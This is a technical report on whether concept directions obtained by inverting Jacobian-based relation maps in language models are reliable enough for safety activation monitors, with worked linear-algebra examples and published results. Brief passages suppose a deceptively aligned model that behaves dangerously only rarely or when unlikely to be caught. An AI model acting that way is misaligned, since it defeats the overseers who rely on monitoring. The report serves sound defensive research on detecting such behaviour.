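# When Inverted Relation Maps Give Reliable Concept Directions for Monitoring Language Models

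## Activations, concept directions and the mathematics of inverting a matrix

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. As it does this, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and a simple calculation can detect many concepts in them. Safety researchers would like to use this to monitor a model while it runs and to catch, for example, a deceptive answer before anyone acts on it. To do so, they need a direction in the space of activations for each concept they care about. They usually find the direction from labelled examples, but they can also approximate one step of the model's computation by a matrix and then invert the matrix. Inversion is delicate and can return a direction that has little to do with the concept. When is a direction found by inversion reliable enough to use in a safety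 monitor?

### Layers, positions and the residual stream

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the computation of layer ℓ in two lines:

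h′ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn(h_(ℓ−1))

h_ℓ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn stands for attention, which moves information between token positions. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately and often supplies stored facts. The plus signs mean that each component adds to the vector it receives rather than replacing it. The vector at layer ℓ is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream.

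An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position. Llama 2 7B, an open model often used in this research, has 32 layers, so a ten-token sentence gives 320 activations, each with just over 4,000 numbers. Position matters as much as layer. If the model splits "Berlin" into "Ber" and "lin", facts about the city tend to be concentrated at "lin", which is where Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) look for them in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*.

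Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, so a concept may lie along any combination of the 4,000 coordinates. There is therefore no reason to expect each one to have a meaning of its own.

### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that some such combination exists for a given concept: that "located in France" corresponds to a fixed direction, and that an activation carries more of the concept the further it extends that way. A concept direction is a unit vector v meant to play this role. To score an activation h, one takes the dot product

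v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … = ‖h‖ cos θ,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and θ is the angle between the two vectors. In two dimensions, with h = (3, 4), the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives a score of 5, since it points exactly along h. The direction (−0.8, 0.6), at a right angle to the first, gives 0. For a fixed activation the score depends on the angle alone, which is why an error that turns the direction is the error to worry about.

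The hypothesis is an approximation. It is supported by the success of simple linear classifiers across many models and concepts, and by the finding that adding a direction to the residual stream often changes behaviour as intended. However, Barez and colleagues list representations that rely on nonlinear transformations and features that are encoded jointly by several interacting subspaces. They also warn that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the only representation of refusal, or a complete one. The same caution applies to every concept direction, regardless of how it was found.

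Most concept directions today come from contrasting examples. The researcher averages the activations on texts that express the concept and subtracts the average on texts that do not. *From Stories to Features* (2026) applies this difference-of-means method to 1,036 concepts, using pairs of stories. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many rarely active components, needs no labels, but difference-of-means directions can be better at detecting concepts. A third option is to train a probe, a small classifier on activations, and use its weights as the direction.

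### Activation monitors and the shortage of bad examples

An activation monitor scores a model's activations while the model runs and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold τ. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version. It computes the dot product of a weight vector w with each token's activation at a fixed layer, x₁, …, x_n. It then averages the results, adds a constant, and squashes the total into a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds τ, the system can run a countermeasure instead of continuing the answer. Lowering τ reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms.

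Activation monitors are appealing mostly because they are cheap to run. The monitored model has already computed its activations, so the monitor adds only the scoring. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes for cyberattack requests roughly matched a full language model used as a judge, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. Developers also use such monitors against prompt injection (instructions smuggled into a document that the model processes) and deceptive behaviour, according to *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026). The alternative is to filter the model's input and output text. According to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), a text filter moves easily from one model to another but has no access to internal states, whereas an activation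 monitor has that access but depends on the geometry of one particular version of the model.

Training a probe for every dangerous state requires examples of each, and these may be scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) describe two ways this could happen. Training may have removed the bad behaviour, or the model may be deceptively aligned, behaving dangerously only rarely or when it is unlikely to get caught. They want to prepare for the second case, in which the developer has thousands of ordinary transcripts and perhaps three bad ones. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, infinitely many directions will typically separate three bad examples from several hundred good ones, and most of those directions are unrelated to the behaviour.

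Having few positive examples harms probes less than this suggests. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on one to ten positive examples and compared a balanced training set with one that added 1,750 negatives for detecting spam or 340 for detecting dishonest answers. They measured AUC, the probability that a random positive example outscores a random negative one. For their five best probes, the extra negatives raised AUC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the advantage almost disappeared. They note that spam is an easy concept for a modern model, and success there does not guarantee success on a novel kind of misalignment. Still, the claim that probes are hopeless with a few examples is a poor argument for using another method.

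Chanin and colleagues make a better argument, that a probing classifier may learn features that merely accompany a concept and miss the direction that affects the model's output. They instead use labelled data to estimate a relation map, an affine function that approximates the step in the model's computation from a subject ("Paris") to an object ("France"). They then invert this map to get a concept direction, which this report calls an inverted direction. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) builds on the method with separate maps for each domain and each level of a hierarchy.

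The method may also require fewer examples of the concept being monitored. To illustrate it, Chanin and colleagues estimate a map from a sentence that places San José in Costa Rica, then use it to derive directions for England and China. If dangerous states behaved like countries, one could estimate the map on plentiful harmless cases and apply the inverse to the rare dangerous one. That is a big assumption, because their relations link cities to countries and adjectives to superlatives, and it is not obvious which relation would have deception as its object. Even if a suitable relation exists, whether the inversion gives a usable direction depends on the matrix.

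### Taking a matrix apart

The relation map can be written as o = Ws + b, where s is the subject's activation and o is the object's. Subtracting the constant b leaves the task of finding x in Wx = y, given y. The lecture notes *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (Melnyk and Neumayer, 2026) call W the forward mapping, y the measurement, and recovering x the inverse problem.

The singular value decomposition shows what W does to its inputs. It writes any real matrix as

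W = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors v₁, v₂, … in the input space, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors u₁, u₂, … in the output space. Σ has the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The superscript T swaps rows and columns. The matrix W maps each vᵢ to uᵢ scaled by σᵢ, that is, Wvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ. Every other input is a weighted sum of the vᵢ, and W maps it to the same weighted sum of the vectors σᵢuᵢ.

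An invented two-by-two matrix makes this concrete. Let W have the rows (−0.8, 0.6) and (6, 8). Multiplying out gives

- W(0.6, 0.8) = (0, 10), so v₁ = (0.6, 0.8), u₁ = (0, 1) and σ₁ = 10;
- W(−0.8, 0.6) = (1, 0), so v₂ = (−0.8, 0.6), u₂ = (1, 0) and σ₂ = 1.

The inverse of W reverses these steps. It divides the component of y along each uᵢ by σᵢ, multiplies vᵢ by the result, and sums these vectors. For y = (0, 10), this recovers x = (0.6, 0.8).

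Now suppose that the measurement contains a small error and is (1, 10). The error is a tenth as long as the true measurement and turns it by less than six degrees. The inverse returns (0.6, 0.8) + (−0.8, 0.6) = (−0.2, 1.4), which is 45 degrees from the right answer. The relative error has grown tenfold, from 10 percent to 100 percent. That factor of ten is the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, and it is the most that inverting a matrix can magnify relative error. I chose the example to show this worst case, so the true measurement lies along the strongly stretched direction and the error along the weakly stretched one. An error of the same size along u₁ would have changed the answer's length but not its direction.

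### Rank, null space and the pseudoinverse

Lower σ₂ from 1 to 0 and the matrix becomes the one with rows (0, 0) and (6, 8). Its rank, the number of nonzero singular values, has dropped from two to one. The direction (−0.8, 0.6) now goes to zero, and so does every multiple of it; together these inputs form the null space. Both (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.2, 1.4) now produce exactly (0, 10), and no amount of precision in the measurement will reveal which of them was the input. The ordinary inverse no longer exists, and the condition number is infinite. (Some writers, Melnyk and Neumayer among them, count only the nonzero singular values, which would make it 1 here. The difference matters when a matrix has thousands of singular values and somebody has set most of them to zero.)

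The Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, W†, gives an answer anyway. It applies the same recipe as the inverse, but only to the nonzero singular values:

W†y = the sum of (uᵢ · y / σᵢ) vᵢ over all i with σᵢ > 0.

Melnyk and Neumayer prove that this formula gives the x that brings Wx as close to y as possible, and the shortest such x if there are several. In the example, W† has the rows (0, 0.06) and (0, 0.08). Applied to (0, 10), it returns (0.6, 0.8), the shortest of the infinitely many inputs that fit. Applied to (1, 10), it returns (0.6, 0.8) again, because no input could have produced the 1 and the formula drops it. The answer looks more stable than before, but the formula always sets its component along (−0.8, 0.6) to zero, whatever the true input was.

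### Three conditions for a well-posed problem

In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out what one should ask of a problem before trusting its solution. A problem is well-posed if

1. a solution exists for every possible measurement;
2. the solution is unique;
3. the solution depends continuously on the measurement, so that as the error in the measurement shrinks to nothing, the error in the solution does too.

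A problem that breaks any of the three conditions is ill-posed. If W is square and has full rank, all three hold, as TU Berlin's *Hadamard Well-Posedness* notes. If W has more rows than columns, a solution may not exist, because the equations can contradict one another; *Discrete Inverse Problems and Regularization* gives this case. If W has fewer rows than columns, the solution is never unique. Melnyk and Neumayer attribute the failure of existence to a shortage of data, but in a linear system a shortage of data usually causes uniqueness to fail instead. A relation map between two layers of the same model is square, so the case to watch for is a map without full rank. Existence and uniqueness then both fail, as in the example, where no input produces (1, 10) and infinitely many produce (0, 10).

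The third condition, continuity, always holds for a fixed matrix, because every linear map between finite-dimensional spaces is continuous, including the pseudoinverse. It can fail in infinite dimensions. Melnyk and Neumayer give the example of recovering a function's derivative from the function itself. If a ripple is added to the function, and its height shrinks to zero while its frequency rises in proportion, the error in the derivative stays the same size. This cannot happen with an activation, which has finitely many coordinates. But continuity only guarantees that the error in the solution shrinks to zero as the error in the data does, and the errors in a measured activation have a definite size. With a condition number of a million, the inverse is continuous but may be useless. TU Berlin therefore separates ill-conditioning, which the condition number measures, from ill-posedness,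 while the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Ill posed problems* counts ill-conditioned linear systems as ill-posed. The stricter usage is clearer here, because a missing solution, an ambiguous solution and an oversensitive solution need different remedies.

Hadamard's conditions also take the matrix as given, but a relation map is an estimate, and the pseudoinverse does not depend continuously on the matrix when the rank changes. In the rank-one example, the measurement (1, 10) gave the answer (0.6, 0.8). Suppose σ₂ rises from 0 to 0.001, which is one part in ten thousand relative to σ₁. The pseudoinverse now divides the stray 1 by 0.001 and returns (−799.4, 600.8), almost at a right angle to the earlier answer. Numerical software avoids this by treating singular values below some tolerance as zero, so the resulting direction can depend on the tolerance the programmer chose.

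## How a relation map is estimated and turned into a concept direction

The same relation map is supposed to take "Paris" to "France", "Berlin" to "Germany", and every other city to its country. Researchers usually estimate the map's matrix from the model's derivatives. Errors in this matrix carry over to its inverse, so the details of the estimation method matter.

### Relations as matrices

The idea is much older than today's language models. Paccanaro and Hinton (2001), in *Learning distributed representations of concepts using linear relational embedding*, represented each concept as a vector and each relation between two concepts as a matrix, and applied a relation by multiplying the vector by the matrix. Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) had illustrated this with arithmetic on the digits 0 to 9, where counting past 9 starts again at 0. If the ten digits are equally spaced around a circle,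 "add 3" is a rotation by 108 degrees, which moves 4, at 144 degrees, to 7, at 252 degrees. Their program learned an equivalent arrangement from 70 of the 90 possible sums and completed the other 20 correctly.

Inverting a rotation matrix is harmless because a rotation stretches all directions equally, which gives it a condition number of 1. The inverse of "add 3", for example, is "subtract 3". But Paccanaro and Hinton learned the vectors and matrices together, so training could place the vectors where rotations would connect them. In a trained language model, the activations are already fixed, and a matrix estimated from them is not guaranteed to be as easy to invert.

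### Estimating W and b from derivatives

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for relation matrices inside trained models. In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", the subject is "Miles Davis" and the object is the next word, "trumpet". The subject's activation s comes from the last token of "Miles Davis" at a middle layer. The object's activation o comes from the last token of the prompt at the last layer, and the model computes the next word from it. All the layers and attention steps between s and o form a complicated function F, so that o = F(s, c), where c is the rest of the prompt.

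Close to a particular subject sᵢ, calculus supplies an affine approximation of F:

F(s, c) ≈ F(sᵢ, c) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ).

Jᵢ is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of F at sᵢ. Its entry in row j and column k is the rate at which coordinate j of the object's activation changes as coordinate k of the subject's activation changes. The approximation has slope Jᵢ and constant term F(sᵢ, c) − Jᵢsᵢ. Hernandez and colleagues average both over n subjects of the same relation:

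W = the mean of Jᵢ

b = the mean of F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ

They used eight facts (n = 8), and each prompt listed the other seven as solved examples to make the model more likely to continue with an instrument rather than some other plausible word. Eight was the most that would fit on their graphics card with GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. For most relations, the scores levelled off after about five.

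Eight facts are enough to determine a matrix with some 17 million entries because each fact yields a full Jacobian matrix, computed from the network's weights. Averaging these Jacobians only smooths out differences between subjects. A linear regression, which instead fits the entries to the facts, reproduced GPT-J's answers less well when trained on the same number of examples. Computing a Jacobian is slow because it takes a separate pass through the network for every coordinate of the output.

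The averages are unbiased if F equals Ws + b plus an error, where both the error and its derivative average to zero across subjects. Hernandez and colleagues' own measurements cast doubt on whether the derivative averages to zero.

### Why the slope comes out too small

They compared the change that W predicts between two subjects with the change the model actually produces. The actual change was 2.5 times as large for athletes and their sports, 4.2 times for countries and their capitals, and 4.3 times for names and birthplaces.

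A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let F be the S-shaped function tanh, with two subjects at −1.5 and 1.5. The outputs are about −0.905 and 0.905, so F rises by 1.81 over a distance of 3, an average slope of 0.60. But the curve is nearly flat at both subjects, where its slope is only 0.18, so averaging the two derivatives underestimates the average slope by a factor of 3.3. More subjects would not help if they were all on the flat parts. In a real model, the slope along the line between two subjects must also average to the total change divided by the distance, so if the slope at typical subjects is too small, the function must be steeper somewhere in between.

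Hernandez and colleagues attribute the mismatch to layer normalization, which rescales an activation to a standard size before a component of the model uses it. Changes in the length of s therefore do not carry over to the length of o, so W can get the direction of a change right but its size wrong. Flattening like that in the example would have a similar effect, and their measurement does not separate the two causes.

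Their remedy is to multiply W by a constant β, so that the map becomes

o ≈ βWs + b.

The value chosen for GPT-J, β = 2.25, raised the share of subjects for which the map reproduced the model's answer from 43 to 59 percent, averaged over all relations.

Later studies found that very different values of β worked best. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, got the best results with β = 7 on GPT-J with another set of relations. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tried values from 0.5 to 5 on two newer models with four relations each. The best value was 5, the top of their range, in four of the eight cases and 0.5 in one. A correction for a slope that is too small should not be below 1, so β must have some other effect as well.

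Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, offer a better account. They write the map as

mean of F(sᵢ) + β · mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ).

The first term is a typical answer for the relation, and only the second depends on the subject. When β is small, the typical answer dominates and the map returns nearly the same object for every subject. In this version, β multiplies the reference subjects sᵢ as well as s, so it also changes the constant term, which will affect the inverse. Hernandez and colleagues' formula leaves b unchanged.

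### Faithfulness and the causality score

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the relation map and the full model agree on the most likely next token, so a map that reproduces the model's mistakes does not lower its score by doing so. However, *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025), which infers its maps with a parameterized model instead of the Jacobian, defines faithfulness as accuracy in predicting the object token.

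The score can also be high for uninteresting reasons, mostly because it depends only on the first token. The model that Rohweder and colleagues examined answered "University" for 54 of 91 people when asked where they studied, and a map gets credit for predicting that word whichever university the person attended. Their maps for US presidents' birth and election years at first scored 100 percent because the tokenizer had put a bare space before each year, and both the map and the model were predicting the space. Correcting this lowered the scores to 74 and 79 percent. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, add that a model early in its training often predicts the same token for everything, which a map can easily imitate, and they prefer the causality score.

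The causality score is where the inverse comes in. To make GPT-J answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, one takes the object activation o′ from a prompt about the guitarist Cat Stevens and computes the edit

Δs = W†(o′ − o).

Adding Δs to the activation of "Miles Davis" should move it to roughly where the activation of "Cat Stevens" would be. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the model's top prediction, and the causality score is the share of edits that succeed. Hernandez and colleagues used a rank-k inverse for W† because W may be ill-conditioned, and they chose k separately for each relation. The constant b cancels in the subtraction. In theory, the edit should also be divided by β, but they found that it worked better without this, so on GPT-J they moved the activation 2.25 times as far as the fitted map implies.

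The average causality score on GPT-J was 0.81, well above the average faithfulness of 0.59, and causality was higher for almost every relation. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that even an imperfect linear approximation is enough for a successful edit. They are probably right, but this also makes causality a lenient test of the inverse, because the real model does the rest of the computation after the edit and may well turn a rough approximation of "Cat Stevens" into the right answer. The causality score can therefore be high even when Δs points noticeably away from the correct direction.

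### Which relations have good maps

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts, including capitals, past tenses and gender stereotypes about occupations. For 48 percent of the relations, they found maps that recovered the object for a majority of subjects. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method the researchers tried reproduced more than 6 percent of its answers. The relations that failed worst had the names of people or companies as objects. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that relations with so many possible answers may need a more complicated computation, spread over several layers.

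The same pattern appears in a newer model than GPT-J, which dates from 2021. In October 2026, Rohweder and colleagues repeated the measurement on the open model OLMo-3-7B for the 28 relations in the dataset whose subjects are named entities. The map for capitals matched the model's output 87.5 percent of the time, while the map for people's fathers matched it 7.5 percent of the time.

| Relation | GPT-J: faithfulness | GPT-J: causality | OLMo-3-7B: faithfulness |
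|---|---|---|---|
| country → capital | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| city → country | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| country → currency | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| star → constellation | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| person → father | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| company → CEO | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

The two faithfulness columns are not quite comparable. Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer that gave the best causality and used one β throughout, while Rohweder and colleagues chose both the layer and β for the best faithfulness. Rohweder and colleagues also made that choice on the same subjects they then scored, which inflates the result. The figure for capitals comes from fewer than ten test countries (87.5 percent would be seven out of eight).

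For a harder test in the same paper, Rohweder and colleagues collected 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B names both cities correctly. The map for capitals and the map for largest cities each got 12 right. The errors included Geneva for Switzerland and Paris for Morocco, which suggests that a map sometimes finds a city strongly associated with the country rather than the one with the right relation to it. Each map got seven of the nine countries from the original dataset right, but only five of the 13 that Rohweder and colleagues had added. They note that the added countries appear less often in text.

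They then exchanged the matrices. The map that combined the constant term for capitals with the matrix for largest cities still produced 12 capitals, while the constant term alone produced none. For these two relations, the matrix mostly carries information about the country, and the constant term determines whether the map gives the capital or the largest city. It seems to follow that an inverse of either matrix would contain little information about the difference between a capital and a largest city, and that a direction specific to one of them depends heavily on subtracting the right b.

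How much the matrix W contributes to the map's faithfulness depends on the kind of relation. Xia and Kalita dropped the constant term and tested W alone on GPT-J. For 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, W alone reached 90 percent faithfulness, against 95 percent for the full map. For relations involving facts and word meanings, W alone reached 40 percent, against 61 percent for the full map.

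A faithful relation map can be useful for monitoring without being inverted. Hernandez and colleagues got GPT-J to make false statements by repeating a falsehood in the prompt. For example, a prompt would state twice that the capital of England is Oslo, then leave the model to complete the sentence a third time. On 11,891 prompts of this kind, the model's top prediction was the true answer 2 percent of the time. The relation map, applied to the activation at the last mention of the subject, gave the true answer 54 percent of the time. When the prompt instead instructed the model to repeat the falsehood exactly, the model gave the true answer 3 percent of the time and the map 63 percent. This is close to what a monitor for dishonesty should do, provided someone knows which relation to check.

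### From the map to a direction

Chanin and colleagues wanted a direction for a single concept, such as "located in France", rather than an edit from one object to another. They used the following procedure on Llama 2 7B.

1. Choose 20 prompts for the relation, spread as evenly as possible over the objects, and discard any that the model answers wrongly.
2. Estimate W and b as above, but from the subject's activation at layer 17 to the object's activation at layer 21. If the object has several tokens, use the mean of their activations.
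3. Compute the rank-192 inverse W†.
4. For every training prompt whose object is France, compute W†(o − b). Average the results and scale the average to unit length.

In a formula, the inverted direction is

v = mean of W†(o − b), divided by its own length.

The map can stop at layer 21 because its output doesn't have to be decoded into a word. Hernandez and colleagues needed the last layer for decoding and could judge only the first token, so they could not distinguish "Bill Gates" from "Bill Clinton". A rank of 192 is very low for activations with 4,096 dimensions. It leaves v with no component along 3,904 of the input directions, but a full-rank inverse did far worse.

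Requiring the model to answer correctly may matter less for estimating W than for averaging o. Merullo and colleagues estimated relation maps from examples that the model got wrong, and these maps worked as well as those from correct examples. But wrong answers would directly distort the averages in step 4. If the model places Paris in Japan, the activation o corresponds to Japan, so the average for France should not include it.

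Chanin and colleagues ignore β because scaling v to unit length removes it. This is correct if β multiplies only W, since the inverse of βW is the inverse of W divided by β. But in the version of the map that Rohweder and colleagues use, b also changes with β, so o − b changes direction and scaling v no longer removes the effect. Anyone who combines the two methods has to choose a β, and that choice will change the direction of v.

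The formula also hides a component that has nothing to do with France. The following rearrangement is derived here and is not a published result. Since b is the mean of F(sᵢ) minus the mean of Jᵢsᵢ,

W†(o − b) = W†(o − mean of F(sᵢ)) + W†(mean of Jᵢsᵢ).

The first term depends on how the object differs from a typical object of the relation. The second term is the same for every object and, if the Jacobians are similar to one another, is approximately the average subject's activation, restricted to the 192 directions that the inverse keeps. So the directions for France, China and Brazil may all contain a common part that represents something like "a typical city". Most of this common part cancels when one compares the scores for different countries, or subtracts one direction from another to make an edit. It does not cancel when a monitor compares the score for a single direction with a fixed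 threshold, so cities in general could raise that score.

### How well the directions work

To measure accuracy, Chanin and colleagues computed the dot product of a new subject's activation with the direction for every object in the relation, then predicted the object with the highest value. They compared inverted directions with those from a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier that separates two groups with the widest possible margin, and with the average activations of subjects that share an object.

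Their causality test differs from the original one. They subtract the old object's direction and add the new one's at every layer, with a step proportional to the length of the activation. They count a success if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, even if it is not the top prediction. The causality scores below are therefore not comparable with those in the previous table.

| Method | Llama 2 7B: accuracy | Llama 2 7B: causality | GPT-J: accuracy | GPT-J: causality |
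|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted direction | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Inverted direction, last layer and first token only | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Averaged inputs | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The inverted direction's advantage in causality was statistically significant on both models in each of five random splits of the data. Its advantage in accuracy is weaker than it appears in the table. On GPT-J, it was significant in only one split, and the support vector machine was significantly better in another. On Llama 2 7B, it was significant in all five, but almost all of it depends on taking the object's activation from an earlier layer and using all the object's tokens. Without those changes, the inverted direction scored 0.74 against 0.73.

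The table's averages give every relation equal weight, however few test examples it has. When Chanin and colleagues counted every test example equally for their significance tests, the gap on Llama 2 7B shrank from eight percentage points to between two and four. Inverted directions must therefore have their largest advantage in relations with few examples. A likely reason is that a classifier for "located in Malaysia" has only the Malaysian cities as positive examples, while the relation map can also draw on cities in other countries. This advantage is encouraging for monitoring rare behaviour.

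But choosing the best of several countries for a subject known to be a city is easier than monitoring. Chanin and colleagues also tested only facts that the model got right, and they left out relations in which each subject has its own object, such as countries and capitals, because no second country would be left to test a direction for "has the capital Paris".

### Where the method does not apply

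The method works only for concepts that fit the form of subject, relation and object. Deception is a doubtful fit because it would need both a suitable relation and a subject token that carries it. Each new object needs at least one example, so even with a map estimated on harmless cases, one still needs an activation from the dangerous case. Chanin and colleagues also assume that each subject has a single object, which is false for a film with several genres.

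The method also assumes that the model has stored the relevant knowledge at the subject's token by the layer in question. Sometimes attention instead adds the knowledge directly at the position where the model produces its answer. In that case the subject's activation never contains the knowledge, so no inverse can recover it from that activation.

Even a correct answer does not prove that the model knew the fact. GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person called Eastwood. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about made-up subjects in 15 relations. The models more often invented an answer instead of declining when an affine map fitted the relation better, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. One model, for instance, gave "United States" as the country of the nonexistent Tedoso Hall. A relation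 map that fits well may therefore describe how a model produces a plausible country for anything that sounds like a place, as well as how it recalls the country of a real place.

Valer and colleagues come closest to testing the method on a concept that a safety team might want. They estimated Jacobian-based maps on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B for a sentence's language, tense, subjectivity and truthfulness, and compared them with probes trained to reproduce the model's own answer probabilities. The maps came close to the probes only for truthfulness. On Gemma, they matched the model's answers on truthfulness slightly better than the probes did, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.92 against 0.90. The maps failed for the other three properties, although the probes showed that at least tense was present in linear form in both models. Each map took about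 half an hour per layer, whereas a probe took about 40 minutes for all layers. Valer and colleagues did not invert their maps into directions, so they did not test whether the truthfulness result holds after inversion.

Replacing the Jacobian with regression would be faster, but it produces a different kind of matrix. Lu and colleagues chose W and b to minimize

the sum of ‖oᵢ − (Wsᵢ + b)‖² + λ‖W‖²,

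where the last term penalizes large entries in W. This is called ridge regression, and they set λ to 1. It worked well enough for measuring how linear a relation is. But the rows of such a W are always combinations of the training subjects' activations (measured from their mean), so its rank cannot exceed the number of training pairs. With 18 countries to learn from, at most 18 of its 4,096 singular values are nonzero, and a rank-192 inverse does not exist. An averaged Jacobian has no such ceiling. It can have thousands of small nonzero singular values, and an untruncated inverse divides by every one of them.

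## Why inversion magnifies error

A small singular value of W means that W shrinks one component of a subject's activation, for example by a factor of a thousand. The inverse multiplies that component by a thousand, which restores it. But the object's activation never matches the map's output exactly, and the inverse also multiplies any mismatch in that direction by a thousand, even though W never shrank it.

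### The error of the recovered vector

Let s be a subject's activation, and suppose that the model produces the object's activation

o = Ws + b + e,

where e is the output error, whatever its cause. If W has an inverse, subtracting b and inverting gives

W⁻¹(o − b) = s + the sum of (uᵢ · e / σᵢ) vᵢ over all i.

The sum is the error of the recovered vector. Inversion maps the part of e along uᵢ onto the direction vᵢ and divides it by σᵢ, so the smaller σᵢ is, the larger the resulting error.

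Two inequalities give the worst case. The recovered error is at most ‖e‖/σₙ long, where σₙ is the smallest singular value, and the error-free output Ws is at most σ₁‖s‖ long. Together they give

‖recovered error‖ / ‖s‖ ≤ (σ₁/σₙ) × ‖e‖ / ‖Ws‖.

The factor σ₁/σₙ is the condition number, and the two-by-two example in the first section reached this bound with an error entirely along the weaker direction. Inversion also greatly magnifies an error spread evenly over all directions. If the error's components are independent and each has standard deviation ε, the average squared length of the recovered error is ε² times the sum of 1/σᵢ², and the smallest singular values contribute most of that sum. Suppose there are 4,096 singular values, with σᵢ = 1/i. The recovered error is then typically about 151,000 ε long, while its part in the 192 strongest directions is only about 1,500 ε long.

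The method scales the recovered vector to unit length, so its original length does not matter, and only the part of the error perpendicular to s changes its direction. If the relative error r of the recovered vector is below 1, the vector turns by at most the angle whose sine is r. When r reaches 1, the bound allows a right angle, and for larger r it allows any angle. An output error of 1 percent therefore gives no useful guarantee about the direction if the condition number is 100 or more.

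### A worked example

Let W be the two-by-two diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0.02, and let b be zero. The singular directions are the coordinate axes, and the condition number is 100.

| | Strong direction (σ = 2) | Weak direction (σ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| True vector | 1 | 0.2 |
| Correct output | 2 | 0.004 |
| Output error | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Observed output | 2.01 | 0.024 |
| Recovered vector | 1.005 | 1.2 |

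The output error is about 1.1 percent as long as the correct output and turns it by little more than half a degree. The cosine of the angle between the true and recovered vectors is

(1 × 1.005 + 0.2 × 1.2) / (1.020 × 1.565) = 0.78,

so the recovered vector is about 39 degrees off. Its relative error is 98 percent, close to the 112 percent that the condition number allows.

Nearly all of this error comes from the weak direction. On its own, the error of 0.01 in the strong direction would have rotated the answer by a twentieth of a degree. Inversion turned the error of 0.02 in the weak direction into an error of 1, as large as the main component of the true vector. If both errors were ten times smaller, the inverse would return (1.0005, 0.3), which is about 5 degrees off.

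A direction that is 39 degrees off still has some value. Its cosine with the correct direction is 0.78, which is a strong resemblance given that two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. But this example has only one weak direction, and a relation map may have thousands.

### The discrete Picard condition

In the example, the correct output has a component of 0.004 along the weak direction and the error has a component of 0.02, so five-sixths of the observed value is error. One can't detect this from the recovered vector alone, but can by comparing the data with the singular values.

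The discrete Picard condition requires the data's coefficients |uᵢ · y| to shrink faster, on average, than the singular values σᵢ. For a relation map, the data y are the object's activation minus b. The ratio |uᵢ · y|/σᵢ is the size of the answer's component along vᵢ, so under the condition these components shrink, on average, as σᵢ decreases. In the example, the ratios are 1 and 0.2 for the correct output, and 1.005 and 1.2 for the observed output. Two ratios are too few to establish a trend, but a relation map gives thousands.

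One would plot it as follows.

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of W.
2. Take a prompt whose object is France, and which played no part in estimating the map, and subtract b from the object's activation.
3. Compute |uᵢ · (o − b)| for every i.
4. Plot these coefficients, the singular values and the ratio of the two against i, with a logarithmic vertical axis. Individual coefficients jump around, so average each one with its neighbours.

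If the inversion is partly usable, the coefficients should at first fall faster than the singular values, then level off once they reach the size of the output error. The singular values keep falling, so from that point the ratio of coefficient to singular value rises, and the inverse mostly returns magnified error. Truncation would limit this by ending the sum at about that point. The spread of the coefficients across prompts with the same object gives a separate estimate of where they should level off, though it misses any error that those prompts share.

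The condition can also fail when the data contain no error. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the singular values of a Jacobian averaged over many texts do not limit how much the activations vary along its input directions. Activations may therefore have large components in directions where W is weak, and then the coefficients need not fall faster than the singular values. The plot does not distinguish this case from noise, but the practical conclusion is similar, because much of the answer lies in directions where a small error would ruin it.

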